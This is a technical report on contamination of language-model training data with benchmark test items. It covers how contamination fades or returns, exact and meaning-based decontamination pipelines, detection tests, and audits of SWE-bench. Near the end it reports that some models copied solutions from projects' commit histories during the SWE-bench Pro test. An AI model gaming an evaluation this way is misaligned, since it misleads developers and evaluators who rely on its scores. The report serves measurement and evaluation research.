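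For example, if γ is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, each step keeps 99.997 percent of an earlier update, and about 5 percent remains after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot test questions faster than this formula predicts, and forgot some even without weight decay. Bordt and colleagues therefore use the formula as a cautious estimate for models too large to retrain. They conclude that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40 percent of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10 percent. These conclusions are extrapolations, because an early update influences all the later ones, and Bordt and colleagues had to assume a value of λ for Llama 3.

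The effect of early contamination also faded in other experiments. In *Hubble*, a 1-billion-parameter model that saw the added texts only in the first quarter of training had not memorised them by the end. In one translation test by Kocyigit and colleagues, 100 early copies raised the score to about 70 BLEU, but the score fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 steps.

The studies disagree about which timing has the largest effect. Kocyigit and colleagues measured the highest final scores when the copies were spread evenly over most of training, higher even than with copies near the end. Bordt and colleagues also found that evenly spaced copies had the strongest effect. *Hubble*, however, found that copies in the last quarter had more effect than copies spread over the whole run. A quarter of training is long enough for copies to be both recent and well spaced, which may explain the difference.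 Developers usually shuffle their data, so the copies of a leaked item are more likely to be scattered than concentrated at one point.

Copies scattered through the training data lose less of their effect, but more training data still weakens it. *Train Once, Answer All* repeats the experiment with evenly spread copies and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained at seven times the Chinchilla ratio. Four copies raised accuracy by about 1 point, compared with the more than 15 points Bordt and colleagues measured in a model of similar size trained at the Chinchilla ratio. With 144 copies, the gain was still 19 points.

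The Llama 2 models were trained on 2 trillion tokens, which is about 290 tokens per parameter for the 7B model (14 times the Chinchilla ratio) and 29 for the 70B model (1.4 times). If the results above hold at this scale, contamination should have helped the 70B model far more than the 7B model. The gap on MMLU-Humanities is wider for the 70B model, as predicted, but the gaps on HellaSwag are nearly equal.

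### Contamination that returns after fine-tuning

Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining, and later training can bring back an advantage from contamination that seemed to have disappeared. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets. By the end of this stage, the contaminated and clean versions scored almost the same.

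The researchers then trained both versions on the benchmarks' training splits, which contained no test items. They used either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked solutions, or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model mainly for correct answers. The contaminated version now led by more than 2 points in nearly every case, and by up to 4. After supervised fine-tuning, this lead appeared only on the contaminated benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, the contaminated version also had a smaller lead on HumanEval and on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems.

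The gap between the two scores is uncertain for any one model, so the consistency across models is better evidence. GSM8K has 1,319 test items, so the standard error of the gap can be as high as 1.9 points if the two scores are treated as independent, even without counting chance differences between training runs. The original Qwen and Gemma models may also have already seen the test sets, in which case the clean versions were not entirely clean and the true effect is larger.

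In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, then fine-tuned them on the MATH training split. Fine-tuning made the test solutions more predictable for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies, but less predictable for those that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models partly forgot the memorised solutions, and what they learned from the training split did not make up for it.

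### Answers that the model has to write out

Schaeffer and colleagues had their models write out full solutions. Accuracy stayed close to the uncontaminated baseline of almost zero with up to 10 copies of the test set in the training data, then rose sharply at around 100 copies. For the largest model, trained on about 7 billion tokens, 100 copies of the 1.4-million-token test set make up 2 percent of the training data, far more than an accidental leak is likely to produce. In the multiple-choice tests by Bordt and colleagues, four copies were enough for a clear gain. This suggests that written answers take more copies to reproduce, but the two studies also used different models and benchmarks, and neither compared the two formats directly.

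A single wrong token can lead the model away from a written solution it has memorised. Solutions were harder to reproduce when they were longer or when the model chose each token with more randomness. At a temperature of 1, a common setting for this randomness, models trained on 1,000 copies lost almost all of their advantage.

Rewording the problems or changing the numbers also eliminated the gains. This shows that the models had memorised particular texts, but models of this size cannot solve competition problems anyway, so they had little ability that training on the copies could improve. The result does not contradict the MuSR experiments, where a much more capable model improved on questions it had not seen.

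Even one copy affected the models' predictions. Schaeffer and colleagues measured loss, which is higher when a model predicts the test solutions poorly. They fitted a curve to the loss for uncontaminated data and extrapolated it to unlimited computing. Almost every model with one copy had a lower loss than this limit. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the format of MATH solutions, because the researchers added the whole test set, leaving none held out for comparison. Still, contamination can be detectable in a model's predictions long before it changes the score.

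### Why deleting text rarely lowers the score

Experiments that add test items to the training data can give very different numbers from those that delete overlapping text, without contradicting them. Researchers who add items report the gain on those items, while deleting overlap shows only the change in the whole benchmark's score. Suppose a tenth of MMLU's questions occur once in the training data, and this raises the score on those questions by 3 points. Deleting all the copies would lower the MMLU score by 0.3 points, which is less than its standard error.

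Leaked questions on the web are also less useful to a model than the copies in most of these experiments, which include the correct answer in the test's format. In *Hubble*, the more copies of Winogrande items a model had seen as multiple-choice questions, the worse it did on the same items in fill-in form. Kocyigit and colleagues found that adding a sentence and its translation as separate texts inflated scores less than adding them as a formatted pair. The *DataComp-LM* search did not require a match to include the correct answer, since any of the options was enough.

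Forgetting is a weaker explanation for the two deletion experiments. The *DataComp-LM* model trained at twice the Chinchilla ratio, and the models in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* trained at about 2.6 times. At twice the ratio, Bordt and colleagues measured a gain of 18 points from 12 copies, even in their smallest model. A more likely reason the scores did not fall is that there were few useful copies to delete. The same amount of overlap could have a larger effect in a model with 70 or 400 billion parameters, but no one has published such an experiment on models of that size.

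The comparison may also underestimate how much contamination contributed, because an exact search leaves reworded copies in the training data and the retrained model can still benefit from them. It is unclear how much this matters. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, fine-tuning on reworded MMLU questions raised scores by about 30 points, but the *Hubble* models that saw reworded MMLU questions during pretraining did not learn to answer the originals. To measure the effect in ordinary training data, researchers would need to train a third model without the reworded copies, which neither deletion experiment did.

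## Exact matching in training pipelines of 2025 and 2026

Touvron and colleagues searched for overlap after training Llama 2, to interpret its scores. Several teams that released open models in 2025 and 2026 search before training and use a threshold to determine which training documents to discard. A false positive therefore needlessly removes some training text, and a miss leaves a benchmark item in the data. Most of the rules still start from a shared run of tokens, often eight long, but add tests to correct weaknesses of the 10-gram rule.

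### How decon scores a document

The Allen Institute for AI wrote a program called decon for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes two phases. The program first checks n-grams at regular intervals in each training document against an index of benchmark n-grams. If it finds a match, it extends the match in both directions and counts the neighbouring n-grams that also match. This saves time because most documents never reach the second phase. However, a short copied run can fall between two checks. If the program checks one n-gram every n tokens, it is only certain to find a copied run if the run has at least 2n − 1 tokens, which is 9 tokens for 5-grams and 15 for 8-grams.

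The first version failed on SQuAD because of a preprocessing error, and on DROP because its items are short questions about long passages. The developers therefore split each item into question, answer and passage. They match mainly on the question, and use the answer and passage as supporting evidence when the question is short or edited. This corrects a fault in Llama 2's percentages, under which an item can count as dirty when only its passage is on the web, and as clean even when its question and answer are both there. For multiple-choice items, the developers match the full text of the answer instead of its letter.

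*K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, uses a modified version of decon:

1. Split each benchmark item into a question, an answer and, if there is one, a passage, and index their n-grams. For questions, these are 8-grams instead of the default 5-grams.
2. Look for an indexed n-gram in each training document.
3. Extend any match token by token.
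4. Score the overlap, giving rare n-grams more weight than common ones and requiring short items to match more closely.
5. Remove the whole document if the score is 0.85 or higher.

The weighting reduces false positives from stock phrases. Suppose a 40-token question begins with 16 tokens of standard exam wording. Of its 33 8-grams, 9 lie wholly inside that wording. *K2-Horizon* does not give its weights, so this example assumes a weight of 1 for those 9 and 5 for the other 24, for a total of 129. A document that contains only the standard wording then scores 9/129, or 7 percent, instead of 27 percent with equal weights. A document that contains only the other 24 tokens has 17 matching 8-grams, and its score rises from 52 to 66 percent.

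Another fault of the 10-gram rule is that a single match makes a 12-token item dirty. Stricter matching for short items addresses this. But very short questions are now harder to find, because a six-token question contains no 8-gram and so cannot start a match without its answer or passage.

In *K2-Horizon*, a copied question without its answer scores lower than a complete copy of the item, so some of these questions may stay in the training data with a cut-off of 0.85. This is a reasonable compromise if the aim is to prevent unfair gains, since a question without its answer usually helps a model less.

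### What K2-Horizon removed

The K2-Horizon team found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents and deleted those documents. Each match pairs one training document with one benchmark item. The counts exclude two datasets that the team was still cleaning, which contain another 12,616 matches. About 172,000 of the matches score 0.95 or higher, meaning they are nearly exact copies, so a somewhat different cut-off would have removed most of the same text.

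MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro account for 84.6 percent of the matches. Matches with some other benchmarks cluster in relatively few documents. The 5,218 matches with the GSM8K test split come from 966 documents, or more than five per document, and 32 documents contain 565 matches with one BIG-Bench Hard task. These documents probably reproduce parts of the benchmarks rather than just happening to quote a question.

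The deletions removed very little of the training data. In the worst-affected dataset, 0.026 percent of documents had a match, and in 35 of the 37 datasets with any matches, the share was 0.01 percent or less. The effect on scores was probably small too, at least for the smaller models. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 22 trillion tokens, at more than 150 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, and the effect of a few copies fades at much lower ratios.

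The team scanned its data for 208 benchmarks but deleted matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. Overlap with the others remains, so anyone who later tests the models on one of them should first search the training data for matches. They can do this because the team has published most of that data.

The search found no matches for GPQA Diamond, but the team says the method cannot find paraphrased or translated items, such as the GPQA questions that leaked into the training data of Soofi S. The risk is greater when language models write much of the training text, and K2-Horizon's data include about 10 trillion synthetic tokens.

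### Training Olmo 3 with and without the matches

The Olmo 3 developers used decon only on data for the later stages of pretraining, because models remember text best if they see it near the end. Much of the contamination came from existing datasets such as Flan, a collection of benchmark tasks rewritten as instructions. Some of these datasets contained complete validation or test splits, with template text inserted between the question and the other fields. The inserted text breaks up a long exact match, but a program can still match the question and answer separately.

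The developers then trained one model on 100 billion tokens of the cleaned data and another on the same mixture before cleaning. Unlike in the *DataComp-LM* experiment, deleting the overlap lowered some scores substantially, including those on DROP, SQuAD and Minerva, a set of mathematics problems. The difference doesn't measure memorisation alone, because the developers removed every split of every benchmark, including more than 60,000 DROP training examples. The model trained on the cleaned data may have done worse because it had lost legitimate training on the same kind of question.

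On GSM8K, by contrast, the model trained on the cleaned data scored higher, even though the whole benchmark had leaked into the original data. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same effect and attributed it to a difference in format between the leaked problems and the test. The *Hubble* results on Winogrande offer some support for this explanation.

### Apertus and token alignment

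Apertus is a family of open multilingual models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the country's national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (2025) describes a two-stage rule. The first stage selects every training sample that shares an 8-gram of tokens with a benchmark prompt. The second aligns the two texts with the Ratcliff-Obershelp algorithm, which finds the longest run they share, then repeats the search on either side of it. The developers ignore runs shorter than five tokens and count the sample as contaminated if the remaining runs add up to more than half the length of the prompt.

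The table shows what percentage of the 40-token item from the earlier examples is matched under this rule and under Llama 2's.

| Training data contain | Llama 2 rule, L = 10 | Apertus rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1 to 30, exact | 75 | 75 |
| Tokens 1 to 30, token 8 changed | 55 | 72.5 |
| Tokens 1 to 30, ten in each of three documents | 75 | 25 |
| All 40 tokens, every tenth changed | 0 | 90 |
| All 40 tokens, every eighth changed | 0 | 0 |

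With alignment, an edit near the start of a run no longer matters much, because the algorithm can match the text on both sides of it. Fragments from different documents are also no longer counted together, because the rule compares the item with one training sample at a time.

The method still misses samples like the one in the last row. Alignment alone would give 87.5 percent, but the longest shared run is seven tokens, so the first stage doesn't select the sample. The developers need the first stage because aligning every training sample with every benchmark prompt would take too long.

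*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to 600,361 examples for training medical models and removed 4,197, or 0.7 percent. All but 84 came from a collection of public medical questions, and most were test questions from two benchmarks, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. The other three datasets are synthetic. For the largest, a language model wrote each question after reading five examples from the public collection. *MeditronFO* describes decontamination as a later step, so some of the test questions may have been among these examples. If the language model closely paraphrased one, an 8-gram search could easily miss the paraphrase. The low count for the synthetic data is therefore weak evidence that it is uncontaminated.

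### False positives in Apertus 1.5

In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to the next version's fine-tuning data, this time with 595 benchmarks. It removed 179,538 of about 6.1 million text samples, or 2.9 percent. A third of these came from one dataset, the multilingual conversations in EuroBlocks, which lost 60,367 of its 346,751 samples, or 17.4 percent. The researchers inspected the removed conversations and found that almost all were unrelated to any benchmark.

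The rule also removed 6.7 percent of an instruction-following dataset. Most of the flagged samples resembled the format of IFEval, a benchmark of instructions whose compliance a program can check. Similar wording in such a sample does not mean that the model has seen a test item. The alignment stage does not screen out these matches, because a shared template can make up more than half of a short prompt.

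Most of the matches in another multilingual dataset, PangeaInstruct, were real. Xu and colleagues inspected 100 of the 9,114 flagged samples and estimated that about 71 percent were translations of benchmark items. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between 62 and 80 percent. An exact search can find a translation only if the benchmark list contains a similar one. This is more likely with a list of 595 benchmarks than with an English-only list, but the longer list also makes accidental matches more likely.

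Xu and colleagues kept the threshold at half the prompt despite the false positives because they considered lost samples less serious than missed contamination. That choice is easier to justify with millions of samples to choose from, but the losses fall most heavily on non-English conversations in a project that aims for broad language coverage.

Text matching failed for image data because so many questions share the same template that nearly every match was false. The researchers instead compared the images' perceptual hashes, short codes that are similar for similar-looking images, with those of about 950,000 benchmark images. This found near-duplicates of ordinary photographs but gave false positives for satellite and medical images, because different images of the same type often look alike.

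### Ignoring common n-grams

Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) handle stock phrases more simply in *MultiSynt/MT*. They translated about 155 million English web documents into 36 languages to create training data. They searched the English originals for n-grams of 8 to 13 tokens from 32 benchmark datasets, ignored any n-gram found ten or more times in the collection, and removed every document with a rarer match. GPT-3's filter had a similar exemption, and NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination* lists ten as the default limit in the software they used.

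Such a limit also exempts widely copied test questions, and it exempts more of them as the collection grows. If all of K2-Horizon's MMLU matches involve the roughly 14,000 test questions, each question has about eight matches on average, so many could exceed a limit of ten. Decon's weighting has no such cutoff, but it may still lower the score of a widely copied question.

The search flagged 34,969 documents, or about 0.02 percent. (The paper prints 0.0002 percent, apparently the fraction 0.0002 with a percent sign added.) Two thirds of the flagged documents matched BoolQ, many perhaps only in the passage.

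Idahl and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the English documents with and without the flagged ones, and found no consistent difference in scores. But they tested only five benchmarks, and the search had found few matches for four of them: 157 documents for ARC-Easy, 109 for ARC-Challenge, two for PIQA and one for OpenBookQA. Only HellaSwag, with 3,034, had enough for an effect to be at all likely. They did not test BoolQ or MMLU, which both had thousands of matches.

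Because of this result and the low match rate, they released the translated collection without removing anything. The collection may therefore contain translated test questions that an English search cannot find. This matters most for multilingual benchmarks, many of which are translations of English ones.

### How the pipelines compare

*FLUX* (2026), which presents a method for preparing web data, used decon on about 62 million documents and removed 243. It calls the result "contamination-free", but that claim is too strong because decon finds only exact and nearly exact copies.

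For its Nemotron models, NVIDIA tries to catch paraphrases and translations of benchmark questions as well as copies. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the company reduces each post-training sample to its problem statement, compares this with every question in 30 benchmarks, and has a language model judge the most similar pairs. NVIDIA adds that inflated scores can lead developers to choose a worse model, because they use benchmark scores to monitor training and to choose which checkpoint to release.

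| Pipeline | Unit and n | Criterion | What is removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *K2-Horizon* | tokens, 8 for questions | Weighted score of at least 0.85 | Whole documents | At most 0.026% in any dataset |
| *FLUX* | n-grams, length not given | Decon score above a set threshold | Whole documents | 0.0004% |
| Xu and colleagues (Apertus 1.5) | tokens, 8 | Aligned runs cover over half the benchmark prompt | Fine-tuning samples | 2.9% |
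| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues | tokens, 8 | Same as Apertus | Fine-tuning samples | 0.7% |
| Idahl and colleagues | tokens, 8 to 13 | A shared n-gram found fewer than ten times | Whole documents, in the test run only | 0.02% |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | problem statements | Language model confirms the match | Post-training samples | 0.09% |

The shares depend on the type of data as well as on how strict the rules are, so they do not rank the rules by strictness. Fine-tuning data consist largely of questions and answers, often from the same sources as benchmarks, so they overlap with benchmarks more than web pages do. A small share can also affect a large part of a benchmark. NVIDIA removed 0.09 percent of its samples, but these matched 1,808 questions across 22 of the 30 benchmarks, or 6 percent of all the questions it checked.

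NVIDIA's method would require far more computation for pretraining data, because a pretraining collection can contain billions of documents, while the company's figures imply about 23 million post-training samples. A compromise is to run a less computationally intensive search first. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a cybersecurity model, describes a search for exact copies and shared 8-grams, followed by an embedding search for paraphrases. Because the embedding search covers the whole training set, it can find reworded items that share no 8-gram. Apertus's second stage does not check such items.

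### A public search of web data

Outsiders cannot run any of these pipelines when a model's training data are secret, but they can search public web collections that its developers probably used. *Infini-gram mini* does this for 24 benchmarks, using its 50-character substrings and Llama 2's cut-offs.

Counting characters makes the results independent of any model's tokenizer, so one search can serve many models. But every character must match, so different line breaks can lower an item's percentage even if every word is the same.

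The results appear in Infini-gram mini's online bulletin, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*. Anyone can submit a benchmark by uploading a file or naming a public dataset. The submitter chooses whether to search for the question or the passage, which affects what a high percentage means.

Researchers can learn from the bulletin that a benchmark has spread across the web, but not whether a particular model was trained on it. A developer may have deleted the copies before training or added others from sources outside the public crawls, such as purchased or synthetic data.

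## Detecting contamination without exact overlap

One alternative method searches the training data but matches words by meaning instead of exactly. Other methods don't need access to the training data because they test the model itself or search the live web. Benchmark makers can also avoid much of the problem by keeping test items private or replacing them regularly.

### Matching words by meaning

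*SoftMatcha 2* represents each word by an embedding. The cosine similarity c of two embeddings is 1 for identical words and lower for less related ones. To compare a query with a passage of the same length, the program combines the similarities of the word pairs, c₁, c₂ and so on, into one score:

similarity = 1 − log_β(1 + Σ(β^(1 − cᵢ) − 1)), with β = 10,000

The score is close to the similarity of the worst-matching pair, and each further mismatch lowers it a little. For example, the similarity is 0.63 between "gold" and "bronze" and 0.85 between "medal" and "medals", so "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score 0.62. Inserted or missing words also lower the score, but words that carry little information, such as "the", lower it less.

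The number of possible variants grows exponentially with the length of the query, so the program builds them one word at a time and drops any partial variant that does not occur in the corpus. With this and two smaller shortcuts, each extra word multiplies the number of lookups by 2.3 on average, compared with 5.2 without them. On the 1.4 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, 95 percent of searches take less than 0.28 seconds, but the index takes up 21.6 terabytes.

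The contamination check calls an item dirty if at least 80 percent of its ten-token windows match. A window matches if the corpus contains a passage with a similarity to it of at least 0.6. By the formula, a window still matches with two replacement words that have a similarity of 0.7, because it scores 0.63, but not with three, because the score falls to 0.59.

This solves one of the problems with the 10-gram rule. The 40-token item with every tenth token changed scored zero under Llama 2's rule. Each of its ten-token windows contains exactly one changed token, so if every replacement has a similarity of at least 0.6, all the windows match and the item scores 100 percent.

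### What the soft search found

The developers checked 2,564 items from seven benchmarks against FineWeb-Edu. Exact matching flagged 338 of them (13.2 percent), and the soft search flagged another 36 (1.4 percent). The developers inspected these 36 by hand and judged 29 to be contaminated and seven to be false positives. They did not inspect the 338 exact matches.

| Benchmark | Extra items flagged | Same question, slightly reworded | Same template, other details | False positives |
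|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| MATH | 8 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| ARC (harder questions) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| GSM8K | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPQA and HumanEval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Several of the reworded questions differ from the benchmark only by a comma or a small word. Llama 2's skipgram budget would not help with an added comma, because it does not cover insertions.

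The template matches come mostly from mathematics. One MATH question is to find the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. A web page has the same question with 139 and 19, followed by a worked solution. It is debatable whether this is contamination or ordinary practice, as it was for the standard programming exercises in MBPP.

The share of correct flags, 81 percent, depends on what the developers counted as contamination. They counted "What is 123 / 8?" as contaminated because a page contains "What is 163/4?", but they counted a question about the greatest common divisor of 25 and 55 as a false positive, although the matching page contains the same calculation for 30 and 56. They also counted an MMLU question about a law on Native American graves as contaminated. The matching text is an article about Kennewick Man that mentions the law but does not contain the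 question.

Rewording could still be common despite the small number of extra matches, because the search compares single words in order. It cannot match "U.S." with "United States", and it would probably miss a question with a rearranged sentence. An embedding search with a language model as judge can find such copies, but it requires far more computing for a corpus of this size.

### Asking a model to finish the question

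Researchers who don't have the training data can test whether a model has memorised a benchmark by giving it the first part of a question and checking whether it produces the rest. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often this partial-prompt test is wrong. He split each problem after 40, 60 or 80 percent of its words and had the model continue the text, always choosing the most probable next token. In the strict version of the test, a problem counts as memorised if the continuation matches the missing words exactly. A second version allows some differences in wording and requires a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.75.

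Anand tested seven open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. To measure false positives, he used 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models.

| Share of the problem shown | False positives, exact match | False positives, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2.1% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 13.1% |

At 40 percent, exact matching also gave no false positives. At 80 percent, the missing part is often only a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess. Three of the models may have seen some of the 2025 problems, but the exact-match rate at 80 percent was still 6.2 percent on the 2026 problems alone. All these rates come from the same 60 problems, so they are less certain than rates from 420 independent pairs of model and problem would be.

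The number of missing words matters as much as the percentage shown. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the ROUGE-L version with 60 percent of each problem shown flagged 31.5 percent of the problems with eight or fewer missing words for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only 5.5 percent of those with 25 or more. For the models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, the rate for long endings was zero. Stock endings such as "Express your answer as a common fraction" accounted for only about a fifth of the flags. More often, the beginning of a problem largely determined its ending, for example when the last words repeated a quantity defined earlier.

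Anand therefore compared each model with models from other families. If those other models also complete a problem well, its ending is probably predictable. Counting only the problems that other families completed poorly reduced the share flagged for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6 to 11.4 percent, and the shares for the five models outside its family to 1.6 percent or less. This comparison would miss contamination that all the families share, and such contamination is likely for a benchmark that has been on the web for years.

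A negative result is weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated. Anand cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, when shown 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, completes 54.6 percent of the problems exactly. DeepSeek trained one of its R1-Distill models from this model, yet the test flagged at most 3.4 percent of the problems for the distilled model after the comparison with other families. The distilled model may have kept an advantage from the contamination while losing the ability to recite the questions, but Anand notes that the result does not prove this.

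The results for Olmo 3 also don't match the overlap in public training data. Olmo 3's corpus has no search index, so Anand searched DCLM-baseline and the corpus of its predecessor, OLMo 2, for 15 consecutive words from the middle of each problem. The test flagged one of the 28 problems found in DCLM-baseline and 16 of the 163 found in neither corpus.

He recommends showing at most 60 percent of a problem, leaving at least 15 words to complete, and preferring exact matches. But a model can complete a passage exactly without having trained on an exact copy. Liu and colleagues deleted exact copies of passages from the training data and retrained the models, which could still complete some of those passages.

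### How an added example changes a model's confidence

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, present a test called CoDeC, which does not require the model to write anything. It uses the probabilities that the model assigns to a text and has four steps:

1. Compute the average log-probability of the tokens in one sample from the dataset. It is higher when the model finds the text more predictable.
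2. Put another sample from the same dataset in front of it and compute the average again for the same tokens.
3. Subtract the first average from the second.
4. Repeat this for every sample. The contamination score is the percentage of samples for which the difference is negative.

Adding an example from an unfamiliar dataset to a model's context usually raises its confidence on other samples from that dataset, because the example provides information about the kind of text to predict. A model that has trained on the dataset has already learned its style and vocabulary, and the added text may disrupt what it has memorised. The score is the percentage of samples that become less predictable when the example is added, so 85 out of 100 gives a score of 85 percent. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80 percent as a strong warning of contamination and scores below 60 percent as no evidence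 of it. For scores in between, they recommend comparing the model with others on the same dataset.

CoDeC was tested on 13 models whose training data are public, and it reached an AUC of 99.9 percent in distinguishing datasets in the training data from datasets published later. The AUC is the chance that a dataset from the training data scores higher than an unseen one, so guessing would give 50 percent. Three older measures based on the model's probabilities reached 75.7, 78.5 and 89.6 percent.

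This comparison was favourable because the training datasets included large collections such as the ArXiv part of the Pile, whereas a leaked benchmark may contribute only a few thousand short questions, each seen once. Scores also rose above 90 percent after fine-tuning on a chosen dataset, but fine-tuning is also much heavier exposure than an accidental leak.

CoDeC gives one score for a whole dataset, so researchers cannot use it to sort items into clean and dirty groups. It also responds to related text. After fine-tuning on part of MMLU, a model's CoDeC score was high even on MMLU questions it had not seen. This makes CoDeC useful for finding reworded copies, but a high score does not prove that the test questions themselves were in the training data.

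Features of the dataset can also distort the score. If a dataset's samples have little in common, an added sample is mostly noise, and an unseen dataset can score up to 60 percent. A dataset with many near-identical samples scores low whether or not the model has trained on it. Labels such as "Question:" can lower the score if they were absent from the training copy, so the researchers recommend testing only the question text. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99 percent on every dataset, apparently because training for chat and reasoning had made it poor at continuing ordinary text.

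Larger models tended to have lower CoDeC scores, which Zawalski and colleagues interpret as less reliance on memorisation. But Kocyigit and colleagues found that the same leaked translations inflated benchmark scores more in a larger model. A very large model with a low CoDeC score may therefore still have inflated benchmark results.

### Searching the web instead of the corpus

*BenchMarker* uses the web as a substitute for the training data. It searches Google for a question together with its correct answer, and GPT-5 judges whether any of the pages found contain the item word for word or nearly so. Pages that only state the relevant fact do not count.

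To test this, annotators looked for 229 questions on four search engines and found 54 percent of them. The program agreed with the annotators on 71 percent of the questions. When it flagged a question, it was right 86 percent of the time, but judging by its published F1 score, it found only about 56 percent of the questions the annotators found. One reason is that Google's search API returns fewer pages than its public search engine.

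The developers also tried exact lookup, searching six training corpora for each question's text. Agreement with the annotators was only 52 to 56 percent, about the same as calling every question contaminated. But the annotators had recorded whether a question was on the web, not whether it was in a particular corpus. If a question was online but missing from a corpus, a lookup that correctly found no match would count as an error.

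Missed matches were not the main source of disagreement, though. The published scores imply that the lookup flagged between 135 and 219 of the 229 questions, depending on the corpus. So many exact copies of whole questions are implausible, especially since the highest count came from the Pile, which is much smaller than some of the other corpora. The lookup may not have worked as intended, so the comparison is poor evidence against exact matching.

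In the full audit, BenchMarker found 47 percent of TruthfulQA and 45 percent of MMLU online. It found almost none of HellaSwag, although searches for overlapping text find far more of that benchmark. Ten models averaged 85 percent on the MMLU questions found online and 75 percent on the others. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, however, they did slightly worse on the questions found online. Removing all the flagged questions did not change the ranking of the ten models.

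If benchmark questions are online, a model with web access could look up the answers during the test, even if it never trained on them.

### New and withheld test items

A model cannot have memorised a question written after its training data ended. Contests such as AIME supply new problems every year, but AIME has only 30 a year. If a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is too large to separate models of similar ability. New problems can also resemble old ones. Anand notes that researchers found versions of several AIME 2025 problems that were online before the contest.

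Contest problems become public after the contest, so later models may train on them. Private items remain usable for longer. For GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, which takes far more work than automatic scoring. Private items are also harder for outsiders to check for mistakes.

Makers of public benchmarks can protect the files with a password or add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to filter out documents containing it. The canary string works only if copies include it, and someone who retypes a question on a forum will usually leave it out.

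### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of a problem, and its changes must pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months.

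To look for leakage, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 knew the correct solution, so a second model checked that it had not given too much away. The published examples include:

- **GPT-5.2** reproduced a fix to the web framework Django from a short hint about a missing username. Its code also checked for a missing password, as the original did, although the hint did not mention one.
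- **Claude Opus 4.5** quoted a comment from the original code word for word and named the file and function that contained it.
- **Gemini 3 Flash** reproduced details of a task description and its fix when given only the task's identifier.

OpenAI concluded that all the models had seen at least some of the problems or solutions in training. Its examples support this, but it did not publish how many tasks each model could recall or how much that recall raised the scores. Some of the recall may come from the projects' public code, which developers have good reason to use for training.

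OpenAI also audited 138 of the benchmark's tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the task description had not requested.

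About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16 percent, were therefore flawed. If no model could solve them without prior knowledge, the highest possible score would be about 84 percent, only 3 points above the record. Contamination matters more for such tasks because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply details that the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, along with the approximate version of Django that introduced it.

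OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer signs of leakage and no model that could reproduce a complete fix. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. OpenAI retracted the recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

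The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. These models found the answers during the test, so searching their training data would not have revealed the problem.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Access needed | What it catches | Main error | Cost |
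|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft search (*SoftMatcha 2*) | Training data or a similar corpus | Copies with small changes in wording or numbers | Misses thorough rewording | A 21.6-terabyte index for 1.4 trillion tokens, then fast searches |
| Partial-prompt test (Anand) | The model's output | Questions that the model can recite | Flags predictable endings and misses contamination that the model cannot recite | One short continuation per item and model |
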